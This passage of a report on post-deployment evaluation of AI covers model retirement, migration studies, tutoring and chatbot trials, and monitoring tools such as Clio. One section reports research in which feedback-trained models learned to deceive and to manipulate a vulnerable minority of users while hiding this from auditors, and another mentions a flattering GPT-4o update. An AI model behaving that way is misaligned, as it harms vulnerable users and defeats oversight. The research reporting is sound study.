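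OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each current model, generally a year after release. Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. Google lists the earliest possible shutdown date for some models and promises advance notice of the exact date, at least two weeks for previews.

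Actual notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. Google gave eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. A developer soon complained on OpenAI's forum that the required notice was missing.

### How long researchers keep using a model

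People may stop using a model well before its retirement date, when access ends. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures how long researchers keep using one. It covers 62 language models and the 108,514 papers that cite them. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the citations and classified each paper as either using a cited model as a research tool or only mentioning it. About 22,500 papers were classified as using one.

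Time to peak is a model's age when the number of papers using it is highest. Lifespan is how long that number stays at or above half its peak. If 100 papers used a model in its best year, its lifespan runs from when use first reached 50 papers a year to when it fell below 50 again. Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts and read both measures off the curve.

With each later year of release, models' time to peak was 27% shorter and their lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released four years after another would last about a third as long (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35). Trišović fitted one curve to all the models released in each year, and the curve peaked after 4.0 years for 2019 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. Release year predicted time to peak and lifespan far better than a model's size, design or openness did.

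Five of the 62 models had no measurable peak, in some cases because their use was still rising when the data ended in 2025, and Trišović left them out. Excluding them could exaggerate the trend, since a recent model can show a peak only if it peaked early. For example, the data can include a 2019 model that took five years to peak but not a 2023 model that will take as long. When Trišović tested for this by requiring a longer record, which removes the most recent models, the trend weakened only modestly. That is reassuring about the trend as a whole but less so about the newest models, because those from 2023 have at most three yearly counts. A parabola passes exactly through any three points, so a good fit to those counts is not evidence that the curve is right. The sample includes no model released after 2023.

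Scientific use is also only a proxy for use in society. Papers appear months after the work they describe, and researchers may switch models because reviewers expect results on the latest one, a pressure that a welfare office doesn't face. The office might keep an old model for years after researchers lost interest in it, or its supplier might move every customer to a new one overnight. Many of the models Trišović studied are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and keep the weights, so researchers who stopped using them could have continued.

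### Papers about retired models

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) studied access more directly in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They used a language model to search 61,077 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for the names of models that researchers had applied to a medical task. They then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, with one mention for each model a paper used.

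In 42% of mentions, the model was already retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years, though only 2.9% of mentions were of models already retired. Where a model had a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, so readers of a typical paper had about a year and a half to repeat the work. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, a third of the papers appeared after the model was retired.

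The 42% is probably too low by now. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement dates, so the roughly 1,400 papers using them did not count toward that figure. OpenAI has since scheduled both models to retire in January 2027. Counting all those papers would raise the share to about 58%, though the oldest will fall outside the two-year window. The study also left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose abstracts don't identify the version used. Retiring a model stops other people from checking published results that depend on it, though it does not make those results false.

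Models can disappear much faster from smaller hosts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used a single commercial host of open-weight models to test how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, some only five days after the last measurement. Sarkar could still re-examine the results because the study had kept 293 raw outputs. One host's decisions are weak evidence about other hosts. Somebody with enough hardware could still run an open-weight model from a downloaded copy, but a deployer who rents one from a host has no more control over its retirement than an OpenAI customer has.

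### What deployers do when a model retires

A deployer can test the successor before switching to find out whether it still suits the setting. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how developers switch in practice, using code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each change carries a date and a short message. Kim collected 22,555 changes that appeared to concern retired models and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people read a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from a retired model, so Kim weighted the results to allow for the rest.

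An estimated 82% of migrations from retired models came after the shutdown date, and the median migration came 39 days after it. Among the late migrations that the coders confirmed as genuine, 40% repaired a live product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest were tidying-up, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many applications broke. Some failures were also easy to mistake for other problems. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code turned the error from the missing model into a normal-looking answer. Users might have complained about accuracy, and a developer could have wasted days adjusting the prompt.

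Developers tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% after a year's notice for the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building chat assistants. In Kim's statistical model, a notice period about 2.7 times as long was associated with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late migration. But the comparison rests on 13 retirements, and notice doesn't explain all the differences between them. For example, 97% of migrations from a preview of GPT-4 that could read images were late, even though OpenAI gave six months' notice. The Assistants API may also be a special case, because leaving it required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model's name, which perhaps made them plan ahead.

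Only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation suite (a stored set of tests), and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checked or evaluated something. Developers may have run tests without mentioning them, and open-source projects on GitHub are a poor guide to how hospitals behave. Still, if institutions behave even roughly like this, most of them confirm that the new model runs without learning whether it still fits the setting where they use it.

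To recheck fit, the deployer needs both versions at once for as long as the effect takes to show, so a stored set of tests is not enough. Comparing two models' answers to a thousand old questions takes a few days, so 60 days' notice is plenty. Comparing two classes over a twelve-week term takes 84 days, which is too long for a 60-day notice and barely fits within the roughly 90 days Microsoft gives customers to test a replacement before the old model is retired. Six months' notice is enough if it happens to arrive before the term begins.

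Deployers can start testing earlier when a possible successor is already on sale, but they may not know which one to test. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By mid-November, less than a month before GPT-5's shutdown, it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Microsoft names its official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, reasonably, because a better model might appear after an earlier choice. A school that wants to test the successor for a whole term may therefore spend the term testing the wrong model.

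Deployers who have done the most to fit a model to their setting also lose the most when it is retired. Some fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. In Kim's data, applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of six new lines of code to migrate, while fine-tuned ones needed nearly 700. OpenAI is also withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning, and it scheduled its Evals platform, where developers kept and ran their tests, to close on 30 November 2026. Developers can keep their tests by moving them to Promptfoo, the tool OpenAI recommends, but deployers had to do this in the same months they were replacing GPT-5.

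### How long studies take

Independent research adds further delays. Björk and Solomon (2013) sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals and found that the average time from submission to publication ranged from nine months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics. The social sciences were also among the slow fields. Journals may have become faster since then, and researchers can post a preprint before review. But the time to publication is in addition to the time researchers need to finish the study and write it up.

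The figures from Wolfrath and colleagues give a rough idea of the delay for research on language models. On average, papers using Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 98 days before its retirement, about 13 months after its release. For GPT-4, the average was about 21 months after release. These figures overstate the time from experiment to publication, since many researchers will have started months after the release. Social research, however, needs more time than the figures suggest. A team can test a model on a set of medical exam questions in an afternoon, but a study of how a tutoring program affects pupils has to wait until they have used it long enough for any effect to show.

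Suppose researchers begin a classroom study on the day a model is released. If teaching takes ten months and analysis and writing take three, a preprint could appear after 13 months. A model that stays in service for 16 months would then have three months left. Peer review adds nine to 18 months, so the paper would come out 22 to 31 months after the release. Of the eight models in the table, only GPT-4 lasted that long.

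The model would also have to stay the same for the whole ten months. According to OpenAI's release notes, a pupil who used ChatGPT from September 2025 to June 2026 could have encountered five numbered versions of its everyday model (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5). Researchers who followed that pupil would be measuring the effect of ChatGPT as a changing service. Parents and school boards may want to know that effect, but OpenAI couldn't tell from it which change caused any harm.

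These delays most affect regulators and schools that have not yet bought the program, because they usually depend on what others publish. A provider can read its own usage logs the same day, and a school that already uses the program has its exam results as soon as the examiners release them.

### Whether findings hold for the next version

A study of a retired model is still useful if its findings also apply to newer models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a dispute about whether one study's findings do. Researchers at Oxford University had found that people who asked AI systems about their health often got wrong advice, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and that newer models had since replaced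 the first two.

The objection is strongest if the finding was about those particular models. If the problem was that people leave out symptoms when they describe an illness, they will probably do the same with the next model. But a better model might ask about the missing symptoms and give better advice, even if users described their illnesses no differently. Knowing the models' age isn't enough to tell which is right, so someone would have to repeat the study with newer ones.

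Evidence that behaviour changes between versions goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to a request to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. OpenAI has now retired both GPT-4 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison through its API.

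Newer work supports the same conclusion. Kim cites 2026 research by Xu and Wu, who examined migrations between commercial models and found that overall scores hid losses on individual questions. A new model may answer 92 out of 100 questions correctly where the old one answered 90, yet get five wrong that the old one got right. A school whose lessons depend on those five is worse off. Trišović cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned to grade the answers of current models did poorly at grading those of later ones. A provider that uses such a grader to monitor for faults may therefore have to rebuild it whenever the model changes.

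Some apparent changes between versions arise because the versions were compared on different prompts. In Sarkar's study, the model MiniMax M2.1 scored 0.96 for consistency and the later M2.7 scored 0.70, but the two had completed mostly different prompts. Both scored a perfect 1.00 on the two prompts they had in common.

Findings can also stop being true because the provider acts on them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after its release to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash nine weeks after version 3.5 and said it resolved developers' complaints about wordy answers. Iterative deployment works as its advocates say it should in cases like these, where users notice the fault within minutes.

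None of these studies followed the same people from one version to the next, so they can't show whether pupils who rely too heavily on one version of a tutor would do the same with its replacement. They also don't measure what share of findings still holds after each replacement, so the four fifths used earlier remains an assumption.

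## Experiments on how people respond over time

A school needs a comparison group to judge a tutoring program, and a randomised controlled trial provides one. Researchers assign pupils to the program at random, so those with and without it are otherwise alike on average. But many trials of AI last only hours or weeks, which is too short for slow effects to appear.

Trials often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. In a class of 100, a gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil ranked in the middle up about ten places.

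### Effects that appear in one session

Some effects of AI on learning show up the same day. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with ordinary generative AI and some without. All the students then took tests unaided. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on knowledge, and the gain was still there a week later, though AI had hardly changed the quality of their essays. The experiment covered only one session of AI use, so it doesn't show whether a student who uses AI for every essay for a year might build up many such gains or might stop practising.

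Over a few weeks, AI help can improve the work students hand in without improving what they can do alone. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* reports a 2026 trial in a course on mathematical proof, in which 75 students got early access to an AI support system and 78 others had to wait. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework. They scored 2.47 points lower on a midterm exam without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Someone monitoring only homework marks would have judged the system a success and missed the lack of improvement on the exam.

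AI can also change how people judge things for themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further towards sad. New participants who worked with the algorithm shifted towards its answers and became more biased than the original participants. Biases grew significantly more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted only with other people.

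Deference to AI seems to be part of the reason. The Debrief, a science news site, reports that participants were less influenced when the researchers told them the judgements came from another person. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgements, so this deference can also help.

These experiments provide some evidence from people for the theory of performative prediction, in which a model changes the population that later supplies its training data. They also complicate repair, because a provider can replace a biased model in a day, but people who have absorbed its bias may keep it for a while, and their answers may then train the replacement. It would take a longer study to find out how long the bias lasts after people stop using the system, which matters a great deal for repair.

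### Four weeks with a chatbot

Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop than a bias about faces. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults for 28 days. They asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. Participants either chatted by text or talked with a chatbot that had a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" one. They discussed anything they liked, a personal topic set each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people,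 emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the study cannot show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

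The assigned conditions made little difference. After adjustment for time spent, the two voice groups scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group on loneliness, measured from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on dependence, measured from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points lower on dependence. These differences are statistically significant but would be hard to notice in daily life.

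More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The association was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to nearly 28, so heavy and light use were not randomly assigned. The team reduced this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week could still have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

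The comparison of voice with text is also harder to interpret because people chose how long to talk. Voice led them to talk for longer, about 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 with text. Suppose lonely people talk for ten minutes in any mode, while voice leads cheerful people to talk that long too. Among the ten-minute users, the voice group will then contain more cheerful people, and voice will seem to protect against loneliness even if it has no effect. Adjusting for time spent can create this kind of error. A trial that assigned some people five minutes a day, others thirty, and a third group no chatbot would avoid the problem.

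The chatbot also had different instructions about how to behave with each voice. According to automated classifiers, it gave empathetic replies in 29% of messages with the neutral voice, compared with 47% in text. It ignored users' boundaries in 14% of messages with the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text. So the small differences between conditions may be due to what the chatbot said as much as to how it sounded.

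Four weeks may be too short a time to develop dependence, which was rare in this sample. The average score was 1.45 out of 5 at the first measurement, which the team took after a week of use, so the data exclude any change during that week. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a longer trial would have had to continue with its successors.

### Harms that build up over many conversations

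Some harms may develop only over repeated exchanges. In a perspective article, which makes an argument rather than reporting a trial, Dohnány and colleagues describe what they call bidirectional belief amplification. A chatbot tends to go along with what a user believes. The user, who may be looking for confirmation, takes the agreement as support and returns with a stronger version of the belief, which the chatbot also supports. Dohnány and colleagues argue that in vulnerable people this can entrench false beliefs, deepen isolation and, in extreme cases, bring on or maintain symptoms of psychiatric illness.

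A test of single replies would miss this because small effects can compound. To take an invented figure, if each exchange strengthened a belief by 2%, ten exchanges would strengthen it by 22%, and a hundred would make it about seven times as strong. Real beliefs surely don't grow so steadily. An evaluator who scored any one of those hundred replies would probably pass it, because each is only slightly too agreeable.

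Experiments on how people respond to chatbots over time are difficult for ethical as well as practical reasons. Researchers should not assign a person prone to delusions to six months with an agreeable chatbot. They can assign such people to a version designed to be safer, but they then learn much more about whether the changes help than about how common the original harm is.

Prolonged use may also change people in less dramatic ways. Someone used to a listener who is never tired or bored may come to expect the same of friends. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of a research project on how prolonged use changes people's expectations of each other, says that little is known about this. Four weeks of five-minute conversations provide only limited evidence about such changes.

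### Training on users' ratings

In the experiments so far, the system stayed the same while people changed. When a provider trains on users' reactions, people also change the system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed how this can go wrong. At the time, developers relied heavily on paid annotators to rate a model's answers and were becoming interested in using ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. Williams and Carroll tested this kind of training with simulated users.

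They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The process runs as follows.

1. The model produces replies to simulated users with different characters and needs.
2. The simulated users rate the replies.
3. Training makes the highly rated replies more likely in similar conversations.
4. Since conversations contain clues about who is talking, the model also picks up which replies earn high ratings from which users.

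If some users reward flattery or deception, nothing in these steps gives their ratings less weight. Someone who wants to hear that one more drink is fine may give the highest rating to a chatbot that agrees. Williams and Carroll found that models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive in the settings they tested. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

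A hypothetical example shows how manipulating only vulnerable users can raise a model's score. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 out of 1 with every user, while a manipulative reply scores 0.9 with the vulnerable 2% and 0.1 with the other 98%, who see through it. The average score is 0.6 if everyone gets honest replies, about 0.12 if everyone gets manipulative ones, and 0.606 if only the vulnerable users get manipulative replies and the rest get honest ones. The overall gain from targeting is tiny, but in conversations with vulnerable users the manipulative reply scores 0.3 higher than the honest one each time, so training reinforces it there.

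The example also shows why a provider might not notice the manipulation. Its average rating goes up slightly, and an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. If one or two do turn up, the auditor may not recognise the manipulation in them.

Williams and Carroll tried adding more safety training and using a second language model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model learned subtler forms of the same behaviour. Because the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users, the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but it doesn't show how many real people are like them or how real people would rate a manipulative reply.

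The worry became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up data and then withdrew it because it flattered users. Studies of students suggest that people can also misjudge what is good for them without anyone manipulating them. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford University review that found students can think they are learning more with AI when they aren't. An AI tutor trained on those students' ratings would get better at making students think they were learning more.

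### AI tutors in different settings

Education has produced some of the longest trials of AI, and in 2026 the results of three of them pointed in different directions.

The most favourable result came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools, reported in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini meant to lead pupils to an answer with questions. For eight weeks, teachers built two lessons a week around it. They set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 SD more on a test developed and run by an outside organisation, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

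*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that appears beside the exercises on Khan Academy and coaches pupils without giving answers. The trial covered remedial maths sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Assigned pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

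On 29 January 2026, while the trial was still running, Khan Academy tried to increase use of its tutor, Khanmigo, by making it open by default, so that pupils no longer had to click on an icon. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. A larger redesign, which activates the tutor throughout practice, reached schools after the trial had ended, about three years after Khanmigo's launch. Finding a fix that worked took longer than detecting the low use, and the trial ended too early to show whether the redesign works.

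The third trial took place at the University of Maryland, which had built its own course assistant and wanted evidence before offering it to everyone. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn 2025 semester. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, and activity on the university's learning platform was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

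Surprisingly few students used the assistant. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the trial, reports that 14.6% ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the tool had harmed only the students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations each to lower the average by 0.29. That would drop a middling student almost to the bottom of the class, which is hard to believe after a session or two. Either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or part of the drop is chance. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also have affected the result.

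The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, offers one explanation for an effect on the whole class. In an interview for Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), she suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable in general, and so prompted students to use other AI tools. If so, the misfit came from how students understood the offer and had little to do with the assistant's answers, so retraining the model would not fix it.

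Another university trial found nearly the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and gave them technical support. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors built practice tutors and role-plays with simulated clients, among other tools. Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD when weighting classes equally and by 0.32 SD when weighting students equally. Most of the exams were supervised and taken without AI.

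| Trial | How students used the AI | Length | Comparison group | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone (Google & Fab AI) | In pairs, in lessons that teachers designed around it | 8 weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD on an outside maths test |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Optional chat during remedial practice | 2 school years | Remedial lessons, often with other software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year on a district maths test |
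| Maryland (Liu and colleagues) | Optional course assistant | 1 semester | Same courses without the assistant | −0.37 SD in final grades |
| 19 universities (Li and colleagues) | Tools that each instructor designed | Terms within 3 semesters | Classes that started a term later | +0.26 to 0.32 SD on exams |

AI tutors may well work when teachers build lessons around them and fail when schools merely switch them on. Li and colleagues explain their own result this way, pointing to what instructors know about their students. But the trials also differ in almost everything else, including the students' ages, the product, the underlying model, the subject and the way of measuring success, and nobody has tested Khanmigo in the Sierra Leone schools or Gemini in the Tennessee ones. In Sierra Leone, where qualified maths teachers are scarce, almost any structured help might improve on ordinary lessons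 by more than it would in Tennessee, where many pupils in the comparison group were already using practice software.

Comparisons within a single trial are safer, because the product and the test stay the same. In the Sierra Leone trial, the benefit rose by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation of prior maths skill, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The tool helped strong pupils much more than weak ones in the same lessons, but the trial doesn't show whether the cause was reading ability, confidence or something else.

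Other trials changed only one part of the arrangement. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a five-month programming course for nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan. They all used the same tutor, but half got a fixed sequence of problems and the other half got problems that an algorithm matched to their progress. The students with matched problems did better on the final exam. The model (M) and the students (C) were the same on average, so the scaffolding (S) made the difference. Oreopoulos and Low cite a similar finding by Bastani and colleagues that high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later unaided exams, while a version limited to tutoring avoided the harm.

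Teachers' use of AI can also affect their students. In Turkey, 193 teachers took part in a ten-week trial of an AI assistant for preparing lessons. According to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, students of the teachers with access became somewhat less motivated, though their average exam results did not change. Exam results did fall among teachers whose students had already been getting lower marks. A provider that monitored only average exam results would have missed both effects.

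Satisfaction was also a poor guide to learning in the trial at 19 universities, where learning rose but course evaluations did not improve and were, if anything, slightly lower. Some instructors read the chat logs to see where students were getting stuck, and several kept rewriting their prompts. One changed the prompt repeatedly and still could not stop the chatbot from answering the discussion questions. Instructors can correct problems within days because they can change the tool themselves, unless the fault lies in the model.

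### Versions, periods and institutions

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, about six weeks into the eight-week Sierra Leone trial. Every class with access switched at once, so the result averages over both models and cannot show which helped more. Google & Fab AI defend this choice by arguing that ordinary classrooms also use whatever version is current.

The Maryland trial has the opposite problem. Its assistant ran on GPT-4o throughout, and the working paper came out in October 2026, around ten months after the semester ended and three months before GPT-4o's retirement from OpenAI's API. The finding about GPT-4o is nearly obsolete, but Rice's explanation, if correct, would apply to any assistant the university offers. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider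 release.

Faster trials are possible, but they are somewhat less reliable. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes short, practitioner-run trials of Medly, a tutoring platform for pupils preparing for science exams in Britain. Pupils with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than the comparison group. But 31% of pupils who took the first test did not take the last, and dropout was higher in the comparison group. The trial would overstate Medly's effect if the pupils who left that group were mainly the keen ones, and understate it if they were mainly those who were struggling.

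A long trial can still measure only short-term effects. Oreopoulos and Low believe theirs is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools, but their main estimates are of growth in pupils' scores from the start to the end of a term. They examine exposure over both years in a separate analysis. Two years is also too short to show whether pupils who had an AI tutor throughout school choose different careers, or whether districts that buy one hire fewer teachers.

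A longer trial would still miss any change that affects both groups equally, because comparing the groups cancels it out. Suppose chatbots in general lead every student at a university to spend a fifth less time on coursework. A trial of the university's own assistant would correctly find no difference in study time between students with and without it, but would miss the drop caused by chatbots in general. In Maryland, students could use ChatGPT or Gemini whether or not they had the assistant, and in Turkey, teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

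Researchers can detect some shared changes by assigning larger units. The Maryland trial assigned instructors rather than individual students, so it could detect an effect on students who never opened the assistant. Researchers would have to assign schools to detect a change in how a whole school works, and districts or countries to detect a change in hiring or national exams. As the units get larger, there are fewer to compare and more can go wrong. The Tennessee trial began with twenty schools and lost three. Staff at one moved pupils between grades, contrary to the random assignment, another could not staff its remedial programme, and the third was closing.

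Institutions may also change because of AI, and trials tend to exclude the places where this happens. Li and colleagues left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments had changed substantially during the study, following a rule they had set in advance. They needed the rule to compare exam scores from before and after. But it also excludes any class whose instructor responds to AI by replacing the written exam with an oral one, which is the kind of adjustment that takes years to spread across institutions.

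## What monitoring of live use can and cannot see

Trials follow a few hundred or a few thousand people under conditions that researchers choose. A provider can monitor everyone who uses its product from the day of release, including people a trial might exclude, such as a class whose teacher has changed the exam. This makes post-deployment monitoring good at finding rare, sudden harms. But a provider mostly sees what people type into its product, and a poor fit with the social setting often shows in what they do afterwards.

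### Ratings and A/B tests

The simplest monitoring tool is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a chatbot's answer. It gives a provider feedback within hours, but only from users who choose to press it, and only about how the answer seemed at the time.

Such ratings can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic adds that approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or sent messages it had drafted. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated the conversations favourably, so a provider relying on ratings would count them as satisfied.

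In an A/B test, the provider randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. Ordinary monitoring has no such comparison group. If a chatbot has many users, the test can detect even small differences. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of unhealthy attachment in a given week, and a new version raises that to 0.165%. With 100,000 users in each group, the provider would expect 150 cases in one and 165 in the other, a gap that chance often produces. With ten million in each group, it would expect 15,000 and 16,500, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain.

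An A/B test detects only what the provider measures. OpenAI's tests, for example, favoured the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it soon had to withdraw. The comparison also ends once the provider moves everyone to the winning version. To detect an effect that takes ten months to develop, the provider would have to keep one group on the old version for ten months, but GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT for only four months.

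### From conversations to clusters

Someone has to look at the conversations themselves to find problems that nobody thought to measure, but there are far too many for people to read, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic built to address both difficulties. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

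1. A model answers a set question about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user wanted. Clio can also record simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
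4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map or as a tree.

A pupil's question about simplifying 6/8, for example, might become "explain how to simplify a fraction", join a cluster called "help with school arithmetic" and end up under "education".

Clio has four privacy safeguards. The model in the first step leaves out private details, and Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the descriptions does the same as the first model, and a final model removes any description that still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues used an automated auditor to check these safeguards on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none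 of the final descriptions. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a local copy of Clio could leak medical details from synthetic chats. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and is exploring further protections.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle.

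Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that those accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which matter more for fit. A model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one in ordinary conversations too. Cluster descriptions also tend to emphasise the worst cases, so simple agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what those categories contain.

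Clusters are better at revealing patterns that no single conversation would show. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic turns off some of the privacy safeguards and lets a few staff trace results to individual accounts.

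### How common the signs of harm are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or emotional reliance in a given week. The table lists these estimates alongside figures from Sharma and colleagues, who also cite a total of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users.

| Sign | Share | Share of what | At scale |
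| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Weekly users | 560,000 of 800 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly users | 1.2 million of 800 million |
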